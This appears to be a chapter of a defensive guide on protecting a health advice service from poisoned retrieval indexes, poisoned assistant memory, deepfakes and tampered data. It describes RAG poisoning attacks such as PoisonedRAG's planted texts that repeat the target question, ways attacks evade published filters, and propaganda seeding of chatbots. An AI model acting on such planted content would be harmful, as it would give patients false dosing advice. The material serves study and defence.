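Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. They prepare the index in advance by splitting each page into passages of perhaps 200 words. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts about similar things get similar vectors. When somebody asks a question, an encoder turns that into a vector too, and the software scores every passage against it:

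score(*q*, *d*) = *f*(*q*) · *g*(*d*)

Here *q* is the question, *d* is a passage, and *f* and *g* are the encoders, which may be the same network. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but if they had only two, a passage at (3, 1) would score 7 for a question at (2, 1), and a passage at (0, 4) would score 4. The software puts the few highest-scoring passages, often five, into the model's prompt along with the question.

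The score measures whether a passage is about the question, not whether it is true. However large the index is, a planted page about the painkiller competes only with other passages about the painkiller. One page is 0.0005% of the service's 200,000, but if it supplies one of the top five passages, it makes up a fifth of the passages the model is given before answering. The same page would probably have had little effect among 1 million training documents.

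Engineers can stop a model from reading a poisoned page by deleting it from the index. They don't have to retrain the model, as they would if the poison were in its training data.

### PoisonedRAG and the attacks that followed

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early test. The attacker could add texts to a database but couldn't read it or query the encoder or the model. The researchers chose 100 factual questions at random from each of three public collections and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question. They added five false texts per question, and the model received the five highest-scoring passages.

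In a database of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The rate was 99% and 91% in the other two databases, which were larger. Zou and colleagues explain that for a planted text to work, the search must retrieve it and the model must give the false answer after reading it. They met the first condition by starting each text with the target question, word for word.

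The 97% success rate depends on that design. About 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned, so the model seldom received a correct one. When the researchers left the question out of the planted texts, the poisoned share fell to 48% and the success rate to 69%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved passages include more false texts than correct ones.

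*Ranking Is Not Deciding*, the October 2026 study of retrieval filters, describes later attacks that need only one document. One of them presents the false answer as a correction supported by the latest data.

The results also depend on the test collection. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks did well on the standard sets but much worse on the expanded ones. More elaborate systems, including agents and those that search in several rounds, remained vulnerable. The service should therefore test its own index rather than assume that either the 97% or the lower rates apply to it.

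### When an assistant remembers a false fact

If an assistant keeps notes between conversations, those notes need protection as well as the documents it looks up. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, describes memory poisoning as planting misleading or malicious items in an assistant's persistent memory. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, told her that a prompt injection typically stops working when the conversation ends, whereas an assistant may recall a planted memory and act on it weeks later.

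Suppose the health service starts keeping notes on returning callers. Somebody posing as a child's father says a doctor has approved a double dose, and the assistant saves the claim. When the mother calls a month later, the assistant retrieves the note and bases its advice on it. Cleaning the web index wouldn't remove the false statement, because it is stored in the notes.

The engineers can record who supplied each note and when, give notes an expiry date, and let users see and delete them. They can also stop a note from overriding official dosing information. The drawback is that the assistant will sometimes lose or fail to use true information, such as a dose that a doctor really did change.

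### What near-perfect filter scores measured

The most common published defence is a filter that checks the retrieved passages before the model reads them. Many of these filters get almost perfect scores in tests, but *Ranking Is Not Deciding* found that those scores often reflected how the researchers had made the poisoned passages.

The study surveyed 21 published evaluations. Eight verifiably used poison that contained the target question, as PoisonedRAG's does. Five used poison with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated text. Two used poison without the question in it, and the published material for the other six wasn't enough to classify them. In one evaluation, the false passages had 119 to 162 words and the genuine ones had exactly 100, so counting words would have separated them almost perfectly.

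To show how little such a test proves, the researchers wrote a detector that only checked whether each passage contained the user's question. It caught all the PoisonedRAG texts in a general-knowledge collection and wrongly flagged 2.5% of good passages. When the researchers deleted only the question from the poisoned texts, the detector missed 88.2% of them. The same deletion caused the sharp rise, described earlier, in poisoned texts missed by RAGuard, a filter published in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025).

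Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false positive rate at the setting the filter would use in practice. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether a filter detects poison or just blocks a lot of passages. One filter, TrustRAG, removed 99% of the poison from PoisonedRAG's top five passages but left the model with no documents for 84 of 100 questions. This was partly because all five passages were poison for 86 of the questions. A team using such a filter should therefore replace the removed passages with others from further down the ranking. *CamoDocs* (2026) adds that filters like this, which remove clusters of similar passages, also discard useful evidence. Its own attack avoids repeating the question and spreads out the false texts so they don't form a cluster, and it succeeded against seven defences.

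### A good ranking with a bad threshold

AUROC measures only how well a filter ranks poisoned passages above good ones, so a filter with a perfect AUROC can still be useless. Suppose a filter scores every good passage between 0.01 and 0.10 and every poisoned passage between 0.20 and 0.40. Its AUROC is 1 because every poisoned passage scores higher than every good one. But if the filter blocks only passages that score above 0.50, it lets every poisoned passage through.

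*Ranking Is Not Deciding* reports a similar failure in a filter that the researchers had trained themselves. The filter caught all the poison in a medical collection until they padded the false texts to a normal length with shuffled words. It had learned to treat short texts as suspicious, so the padding lowered the false texts' scores. Its AUROC was still 0.953, but at its usual threshold it missed 98.6% of the poison. When the researchers moved the threshold so that the filter wrongly flagged 5% of good passages, it missed 32.1%.

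A different kind of model trained on the same features still caught all the padded poison, so the failure isn't inevitable. The tests were also small, with 40 questions per collection, and the researchers had to rebuild several of the published filters. But these limits are no reason to omit a false positive rate, which any developer can measure on passages known to be good.

The service can set its threshold in the same way. Its engineers would run the filter on a few thousand passages that pharmacists have checked and decide how many wrong flags they can accept. Even if the filter wrongly flags only 5% of good passages, a question that retrieves five of them has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of losing at least one, assuming the errors are independent. The engineers should then add test poison to a private copy of the index, including some passages of ordinary length that don't repeat the question,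 and count how many poisoned passages are retrieved, how many get past the filter and how often the answer changes.

### The Pravda network

The most prominent claim of retrieval poisoning outside the laboratory is about Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have very few readers, and one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month. The group inferred that the likely audience was AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

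In March 2025, the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 34% of 450 answers, rebutted them in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%. Fifty-six answers, or 12%, linked to Pravda articles.

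*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the HKS Misinformation Review, reported much lower rates a month later. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each question from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited Pravda. They attributed the citations to data voids, which are topics with little reliable text, and found little evidence of grooming.

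The wording of the questions accounts for much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. One of its questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", whereas Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no answer. The scoring also differed, because NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

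The chatbots in the HKS average also differed widely. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda, while Grok cited it in 6 of its 104 answers and Copilot in 28 (27%). All 34 citations were in answers to NewsGuard's questions or to narrow questions modelled on Pravda stories. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions. That argument is weak, because planted pages would take effect first where they had the least competition. A data void explains why the search found a Pravda page, but not why somebody published it, so a void and grooming can both contribute to the same answer. The researchers accept that a campaign could target voids, but they think Pravda copies too indiscriminately to be doing so.

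Neither audit shows that Pravda changed any model's weights, because a link to a Pravda page shows only that the chatbot found the page in a search. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that almost a fifth of the chatbot answers it collected cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but it says outsiders don't have enough data to assess whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

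### The audits of 2026

Three audits from the second half of 2026 suggest that the result depends largely on the choice of questions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a sanctioned Russian group, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims.

The Global Disinformation Index, which rates the risk of disinformation on news sites, deliberately asked the models about data voids. In its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Many of these answers named the source or added a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it (roughly 34% of all its answers), and Claude in 28% (roughly 20% of all its answers).

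The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), has the most reassuring results. It describes a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. Five models gave nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions drawn from the propaganda agreed with it, and the share was lower for ordinary questions.

| Audit | Questions | Answers | Result |
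|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each asked in three ways | 450 from 10 chatbots | 34% repeated the claim, some with a caution |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 from 5 models | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 128 from each of 2 models | About 70% repeated the claim, many with a source or warning |
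| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 from 5 models | Under 10% agreed with the propaganda |

The selection of questions explains the high rates in earlier work better than a lack of scale, the main reason Greene and Shapiro give. A small sample makes a rate uncertain but not necessarily too high. The selection of questions also explains how a low average and a high rate in data voids can both be correct. A chatbot is unlikely to repeat Pravda's version when asked about the war in general, but it may well do so when asked about an obscure village.

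A health service has data voids too, such as the rare drug with only six pages about it. The engineers can find these voids in the index by running their high-risk questions through the search and counting how many different owners the top results have, as they did for the training documents. If the results for a question have too few owners, a pharmacist could write a page for the index, which would help fill the void without excluding any documents.

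### Choosing rules for the index

The service has five further options. All of them except visible citations exclude or delay some good pages.

| Measure | What it makes harder | Cost in coverage | Cost in freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved sources only | Planting a page on an unknown site | High, especially on rare subjects | New sites wait for review |
| Agreement between independent sources | Changing an answer with one page | High where few sources exist | High when one body announces news first |
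| Limit per domain | Filling the top five from one site | Some good passages from the same site | None |
| Delay before new pages count | Brief edits and sudden floods of pages | None once the delay ends | Every new page arrives late |
| Visible citations | Hiding where an answer came from | None | None |

An approved list of publishers offers the strongest protection. Suppose the engineers approve 300 publishers, who supply 120,000 of the 200,000 pages. The model can no longer look up the other 80,000, which may include patient groups' accounts of unusual side effects. An approved publisher can also still make a mistake or be hacked.

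A list of banned sites would keep more pages available but give less protection. NewsGuard points out that Pravda keeps adding domains and that its claims also appear at their original sources. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for 1 of 34 answers instead of 30. Ten answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference.

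The service could also give a dose only if two independent sources agree on it. Separate websites may not be independent, however. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes cited Pravda pages, so a claim on three sites may have a single origin. The rule would also hold back a drug recall until a second source reported it, so the regulator's own notices need an exemption.

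A limit of one passage per domain would have forced PoisonedRAG's attacker to use five domains for each question instead of one. That would deter an amateur, but the Pravda network had 150 domains. Engineers should therefore apply the limit to each owner rather than each domain where they can identify the owners. The limit will still exclude some good material, for example when a regulator's second-best passage is more useful than the best passage from any other source.

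If new pages wait 14 days before entering the index, the engineers and other readers have time to notice a false one. The delay has to cover edits too, or an attacker could get an innocent page accepted and rewrite it later. But delaying edits means the index would keep showing an old dose for two weeks after a publisher corrected it. Outbreak notices and safety corrections from approved health agencies should therefore be exempt from the delay, although this makes those agencies' websites more attractive targets.

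Showing citations doesn't exclude any sources, but it relies on readers to check them. Chatbots give readers little help. In the HKS study, only one of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting a false claim explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so the visible links didn't show everything it had used. The service should keep its own log of the passages the model received for each answer. If a pharmacist reports a wrong dose, engineers can then find the page it came from and other answers that page may have affected.

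The service can apply stricter rules to riskier questions. For doses, drug interactions and emergencies, it could use only approved sources and refer the caller to a pharmacist if those sources don't cover the subject. For a question about choosing a walking shoe, it could search all 200,000 pages, with a limit per domain and visible citations as the only safeguards. Strict rules will make the model decline more often, and an attacker may also plant documents to make it decline, so the engineers should track refusals by subject.

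## Checking images, voices and video for deepfakes

Users can send fakes directly to the health advice service, and rules for the search index don't stop them. Someone can phone with a cloned voice or upload a picture of a rash that never existed, and the model may then give good advice for a situation that isn't real. Detectors and people both miss many current fakes and flag many genuine recordings as fake, so the service also needs checks that work even when a fake goes undetected.

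### How software makes a fake

To swap a face, software reduces each frame of real footage to a description of the person's pose and expression. It then draws somebody else's face with the same pose and expression and blends it into the frame. A lip-sync fake changes only the mouth, so that a real speaker appears to say words they never said.

Voice cloning starts with a recording of the target. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the usual parts of a cloning system: one network condenses the recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice, another produces a pattern of sound in that voice, and a vocoder converts the pattern into audio.

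Fully generated video need not contain any real footage. The older method, the generative adversarial network (GAN), trains one network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones, so that each improves in response to the other. Diffusion models have overtaken GANs on many image and video tasks. They start with random noise and remove it step by step until the result fits the user's text or starting picture.

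| Kind of fake | Traces it may leave | What can hide them |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Blurred edges around the face, mismatched light, flicker between frames | Compression, a small picture |
| Lip-sync fake | Mouth shapes that don't fit the sounds | Poor video, a turned head |
| Voice clone | Odd rhythm or breathing, patterns from the vocoder | A phone line, background music |
| Fully generated image or video | Impossible hands or objects, unusual patterns in the pixels | Resizing, very short clips |

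The service often works under the conditions in the last column. Users' photos usually arrive compressed, and an ordinary phone line removes much of the high-pitched sound.

### Where fakes enter the pipeline

In a live identity check, software compares a person's face or voice with a record. Criminals have tried for several years to fool remote checks with face swaps, as in the ID.me case. According to the Hong Kong Government, police suspected a syndicate of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. The applications involved HK$200,000, and police arrested nine people.

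An attacker can get a false face into a facial identity check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a mask, a printed photo or a screen. Software may detect glare, the edge of the screen or a lack of depth. In an injection attack, the attacker sends a prepared video into the data stream in place of the camera's output. A check designed to detect a screen may accept this video because no screen was placed in front of the camera.

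To stop injection, the app has to verify that the pictures come from the phone's own camera. It can also ask the user to do something unpredictable, such as turning their head in a randomly chosen direction. That defeats a recording, but an attacker using live face-swapping software may be able to follow the instruction. On an ordinary phone call, the service can't verify the caller's equipment.

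People also submit fakes as evidence, such as a photo of a symptom or a voicemail from a doctor. Fake medical images are especially dangerous because a small edit can change the diagnosis. Someone could add a shadow to a chest scan to support an insurance claim, or remove one so that a patient goes untreated, and leave nearly all of the image unchanged. The service can ask the hospital for its own copy of the scan, which is a better check than studying the submitted file.

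Engineers may also unknowingly collect fakes in their training data. Suppose the service builds a classifier for photos of rashes, and 500 of its 50,000 training photos are generated pictures that show measles incorrectly (all figures here are invented). Planting those pictures to mislead the classifier would be data poisoning, but pictures generated for other reasons could cause the same errors. If the engineers used a detector with a 5% false positive rate to remove the fakes, they would also discard about 2,475 of the 49,500 genuine photos.

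### What detectors look for

The simplest detectors search for artefacts like those in the table. A program might compare the fine noise in a face with the noise in the background, because the two should be similar if one camera recorded both.

Other detectors measure physiological signals such as the pulse. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, so software can estimate the pulse from good video by tracking the average colour of the cheeks and forehead. A generated face may have no consistent pulse, but a face swap may retain some of the pulse from the original footage, and compression can erase the pulse from a genuine video.

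A detector can also compare sound with lip movements. People close their lips to say "p", "b" or "m", so an open mouth during these sounds is suspicious. A dubbed film fails the same test even if nobody used AI to alter the picture.

Many current detectors are classifiers trained on examples labelled real or fake, and they use whatever distinguishes the two groups. If the fakes are compressed differently from the genuine pictures, a detector can score well by measuring compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that researchers found shortcuts of this kind in GenImage, a collection of millions of images covering eight generators.

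A classifier that has learned a real trace of forgery can still fail on a new generator. For example, a network that recognises the blended edge of a swapped face can miss a fully synthetic video, which has no such edge. *VIGIL* (2026) tested image detectors at five levels, from generators in the training data to unknown ones on social media, and found that the gap in performance widened at the higher levels.

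### Detectors outside the laboratory

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and the checking service TrueMedia.org had flagged as possibly AI-made in 2024. They then tested nine openly available detectors on this material, three for each medium.

Chandra and colleagues found that the detectors' average AUROC, or ranking score, was lower on this material than on the collections their developers had used, by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The separate scores they list for the three video detectors work out to a drop of only about 41%. Those detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on this material, little better than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

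The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio recordings and 82% of the images. The audio score probably overstates the detectors' accuracy, because when the researchers couldn't trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake.

These scores are out of date, since both the fakes and the detectors are from 2024. The collection was also unusually hard, because people submitted items they couldn't judge themselves. The analysis of errors is likely to stay useful for longer. Even after further training on part of the collection, audio detectors missed many more fakes when music was playing, and they were less accurate in languages other than English. Video detectors without this further training were 31% less accurate when only some of the faces in a video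 were fake.

That last result suggests that a small edit to a medical scan would be hard to detect. But Chandra and colleagues included only pictures with realistic faces, so their scores don't apply directly to scans or photos of rashes.

### The benchmarks of 2026

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test with 271 genuine clips of one person speaking and 2,420 matching fakes from seven recent video generators. Nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, an older collection of altered faces, had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.70 on this test. One detector that had scored 0.943 on a collection of face swaps and talking faces scored 0.498 here.

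Some scores were much worse than guessing. The detector Effort had an AUROC of 0.136 on clips from Grok Imagine, so it rated a genuine clip as more suspicious than a Grok fake about 86% of the time.

Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best detector, GenD-PE, on fakes from one open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. The table shows its AUROC on four commercial generators it hadn't trained on, and the results of a test on people.

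| Generator | Fakes that people recognised | Detector before retraining | Detector after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 0.665 | 0.968 |
| Kling 3.0 | 58.5% | 0.710 | 0.699 |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 0.766 | 0.956 |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 0.883 | 0.931 |

Retraining greatly improved detection of clips from Grok and Veo but not from Kling, and retraining on another generator, LTX 2.3, lowered the detector's average score. Old training data therefore explains much of the failure, but adding clips from any one new generator doesn't reliably fix it. A team buying a detector should ask when the vendor last updated it and which generators it has been tested against. The clips in DF26 were silent and five seconds long, so the benchmark doesn't test methods that compare sound with lip movements.

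A good benchmark score can also be weak evidence that a detector is skilled at finding forgeries. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) took networks that had not been trained to detect fakes and added a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of a network's outputs. On one large video benchmark, this approach reached an average AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best specialised detector. They conclude that such benchmarks largely measure a general understanding of video. The simple classifier may still be using real signs of forgery, but its success is a reason not to buy an elaborate detector based on a benchmark score alone.

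Their audio test is more relevant to the service's phone line. The classifier caught an average of 88.8% of fake English speech across 84 generators, ranging from 39.2% for the hardest generator to 100% for several others. A vendor's true positive rate therefore depends heavily on which voice generators the vendor tested. The collection contained only fakes, so the test could not measure a false positive rate.

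Ordinary handling of a file can also make a detector less reliable. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites a benchmark in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, which reports on a competition with 337 participants, calls detection "nearly worthless in the real world" if slight degradation makes it fail. The service should test any detector on photos that have passed through its own upload system.

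The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. The service's engineers therefore shouldn't rely on their own general-purpose model instead of a detector to check whether a photo is real.

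### Government trials of face checks

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested 18 systems that judge whether a live person is in front of the camera. Six were active, meaning the user has to do something, and 12 were passive. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only three of the active systems and one of the passive ones accepted few enough attacks to meet the trial's minimum standard.

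The successful passive system, made by Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users. The better choice depends on the use, because a service for sick people may care more than a bank does about wrongly refusing someone.

The trial tested presentation attacks, such as masks and screens, so its results don't show how well the systems would resist an injected video. DHS is now extending its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026). Testing documents matters because a face check is useless if the face matches a forged card. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that none of seven document checkers proved robust in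 an earlier part of the programme.

Britain has also held a detection challenge with more than 350 experts and set up a framework for testing detectors against fraud and impersonation. The UK Government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, published in February 2026, reports no scores from either.

### Can people do better?

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that people did about as well as chance. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found an accuracy of 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve people's detection of fake faces. That is considerably better than usual, but still means nearly four mistakes in every ten judgements.

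People's accuracy varies widely around these averages, depending on the fake. *Is this real?* cites video studies in which accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%, and other studies in which people were overconfident about recognising fake faces.

In the DF26 study, an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labelled 52.6% of the fake clips as fake, but only 24.0% of the genuine ones. Someone with no ability to tell them apart would label both kinds fake equally often, so Shykula and colleagues understate the volunteers' ability when they call the 52.6% close to chance.

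The volunteers could not tell the fakes that LTX 2.3 made from a starting picture from genuine clips. They recognised 25.2% of these fakes, almost exactly the rate at which they called genuine clips fake. Three of the detectors had AUROCs of about 0.8 on the same fakes. People and software evidently notice different things, so using both can help, although staff would still need a rule for cases where the two disagree.

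Fake voices are no easier for people to detect. In *Warning*, a 2023 experiment on cloned speech, listeners misjudged a quarter of the clips, and hearing examples beforehand barely helped. Averaging many listeners' judgements gave an AUROC of about 0.95, but the service can't assemble a panel for every call.

### Nine fakes and 500 real callers

Suppose the service receives 10,000 calls, 10 of them fake, and runs a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 9 fake calls and about 500 of the 9,990 genuine ones, so only about 1.8% of the flagged calls are fake. These figures are invented, but they show the same problem that arises when poisoned data is rare.

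Fakes may well be rare in practice. The Hong Kong Government counted three deepfake fraud cases reported to the police between January and November 2024, although victims don't notice or report every fraud.

The effect of a flag on the odds is simple to calculate:

odds after a flag = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Here a flag from the detector multiplies the odds that a call is fake by 18, from 10 fakes per 9,990 genuine calls to 9 per 500. A flag is a good reason for an extra check that takes a genuine caller a few minutes, but a very poor reason to refuse advice or accuse somebody of fraud. A caller who isn't flagged could still be fake, because the detector misses one of the ten fakes.

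The detector's flags are more often right if the service checks only the calls that an attacker would have reason to fake. Suppose 200 of the calls ask for a change to a patient's record, and all 10 fakes are among them. If the service checks only those 200, the detector flags 9 fakes and about 10 genuine callers, so nearly half of its flags are right.

But if there are only 200 such calls, staff could call all of them back and do without the detector. That would take fewer than half as many calls as following up all 509 flags and would also cover the fake that the detector missed. Hatami and colleagues similarly argue, from a case study of an electricity grid, that detectors alone shouldn't decide what happens in safety-critical systems.

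### How a phone call would have stopped the Arup fraud

In January 2024, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message from someone posing as the company's UK-based chief financial officer. He was suspicious at first, but then joined a video conference with what appeared to be several colleagues. *Deepfake scam video cost company $26M* reports that, according to police, everyone else on the call was fake. The fraudsters had made the videos in advance from public footage of the people they impersonated.

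The fake finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*. China Daily (2024) reports that further instructions came by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million. Fortune (2024) reports that he discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office in Britain, and that Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, suggested the term "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*.

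The check with head office would have stopped the fraud if the employee had made it before the first transfer, using a number from the company's own directory. He had already received a message, a video call and further texts that were consistent with each other, but the fraudsters controlled all of them. Checking through a second channel helps only if the organisation set up that channel itself.

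A limit on what one employee could authorise would also have helped. The transfers averaged more than HK$13 million each, so requiring a colleague to approve any payment above HK$1 million to a new account would have involved a second person before most of the money left. Asking the finance chief a question might have worked too, because the recorded executives couldn't answer. Relying on questions is a weaker safeguard now, because a fraudster using a live voice or face clone could reply.

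At the health service, the equivalent fraud is a caller who uses a clone of a doctor's voice to request a change to a medication note. Staff should end the call, find the surgery's number in an official directory and ring back. An attacker who can divert the surgery's line or change its directory entry could still receive that call, so staff should verify a recently changed number separately.

The service can also refuse to change a record on the basis of a single call. The requested change would appear beside the existing note, marked as unconfirmed, until somebody confirms it. These rules will delay some real doctors, and at night a surgery may not answer, so the service needs an on-call pharmacist who can contact the doctor another way and handle urgent corrections. General advice that changes no record can go ahead without these checks, so most callers will avoid the delay.

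### When people dismiss a genuine recording

As people learn how good fakes have become, someone caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly call it fake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". The service could face this problem if a patient produced a recording of a wrong dose and a manager claimed the patient had fabricated it.

Experiments show that people and software often make this mistake without any encouragement. The DF26 volunteers called about a quarter of its genuine clips fake, along with 27.2% of the genuine clips from another recent collection. They knew they were looking for fakes, which may have made them more suspicious than people usually are. In *Warning*, detectors trained under different conditions had an AUROC of only 0.25, so they usually rated genuine speech as more suspicious than cloned speech. After further training, one image detector in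 the study by Chandra and colleagues called everything fake.

These results measure honest errors. They don't show how often someone with a motive succeeds in discrediting a true recording, which also depends on how much the audience trusts the person denying it.

Unreliable detectors make it easier to deny that a genuine recording is real. If ten detectors each have a 5% false positive rate and make independent errors, a genuine recording has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one flag. Someone could run all ten and publish only the result that suits them. Anyone who presents a detector's result should therefore report every detector they tried and its result.

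Tracing a recording to its source is usually more convincing. When Chandra and colleagues labelled their collection, they looked for original sources, compared clips with full-length versions and consulted professional fact-checkers. In a second review of about a tenth of the material, the reviewer reversed a "real" or "fake" label for 2.1% of the videos, 0.6% of the audio and none of the images. The researchers excluded items that remained "unknown", so their task was easier than judging every recording that arrives.

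In the patient's case, the manager should compare the patient's recording with the service's own copy of the call and its log of the passages the model received. If the service has kept neither, it has no good grounds for calling the recording fake, even if a detector classifies it as fake.

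## Recording where data and media came from

A manager who compares a disputed recording with the service's own copy is checking where the recording came from, which is easier than judging whether it sounds real. The same approach works for documents, photos and whole datasets if somebody has kept a record, called provenance, of where the data came from and what people have done to it since. Provenance can show that a file is the one a particular source released, but somebody still has to decide whether to believe that source. Hershkovitz wants government agencies to require these records while developers are creating datasets and models, because waiting until deployment is too late.

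### Hashes, signed lists and snapshots

A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length number that a program calculates from a file's contents. A common method, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit of a dosing interval in a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash as the original.

Suppose the health service's engineers saved the address, date and hash of each of their 1 million documents in January, and downloaded from the same addresses again in June. These four pages are invented.

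| Page | Text in January | Text in June | Hashes | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's advice on fever | Correct | Unchanged | Match | Keep |
| Closed clinic's advice, at an address with a new owner | Correct | Wrong dose | Differ | Reject the new text |
| Regulator's product page | Old interval | New official interval | Differ | Accept the new text |
| Planted painkiller article | Wrong interval | Unchanged | Match | Reject |

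The hash check catches the change to the clinic's page after somebody bought its expired domain. The painkiller article passes the check because it was already false when the engineers first hashed it. The regulator's page shows why a person should review changes on important subjects instead of letting the software discard every changed page.

Many web pages change daily because of advertisements or dates. Engineers can save one hash of the raw download and another of the extracted text, and review a page only when the text hash changes.

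Someone with a stolen password could edit a document and replace its hash in the list. To prevent this, the engineers can use a private key to sign the list's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that nobody has changed the list since. A million SHA-256 hashes take up 32 megabytes, so the engineers can keep copies in several places. They should keep the private key where an ordinary staff password can't reach it, and have a second person approve each signature, since an insider who can sign alone can sign a list that includes poisoned documents. A signed list also reveals deletions, because a missing document still has an entry.

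A hash can't restore a document's old text, so the engineers also need versioned snapshots, which are numbered copies of the whole dataset. If they record which version they used to train each model, they can later work out which models were trained on a bad page. An access log shows who changed what and when, provided that the people it records can't edit it.

If an intruder alters 30 documents in March, engineers can use the signed list to identify them, the log to see which account made the changes and when, and the snapshot to recover the original text. Once a pharmacist has found one of the planted painkiller articles, the engineers can also use the saved addresses to look for others from the same owner.

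### How a photo gets its Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, writes the main standard for signed records in media files. It calls these records Content Credentials. C2PA released version 2.3 of the specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), in January.

1. The phone takes the picture. A component called a claim generator writes assertions about it, such as the time and the fact that a camera captured it. One assertion contains a hash of the image.
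2. The claim generator collects the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the phone stores in the photo's file. A trusted authority can add a signed time, so that software can still check the signature after the signer's certificate has expired.
3. The parent crops the photo. If the editing app supports C2PA, it adds a second manifest that describes the crop, contains a new hash and keeps the first manifest as history.
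4. The health service's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and looks for the signers on a list of trusted ones.

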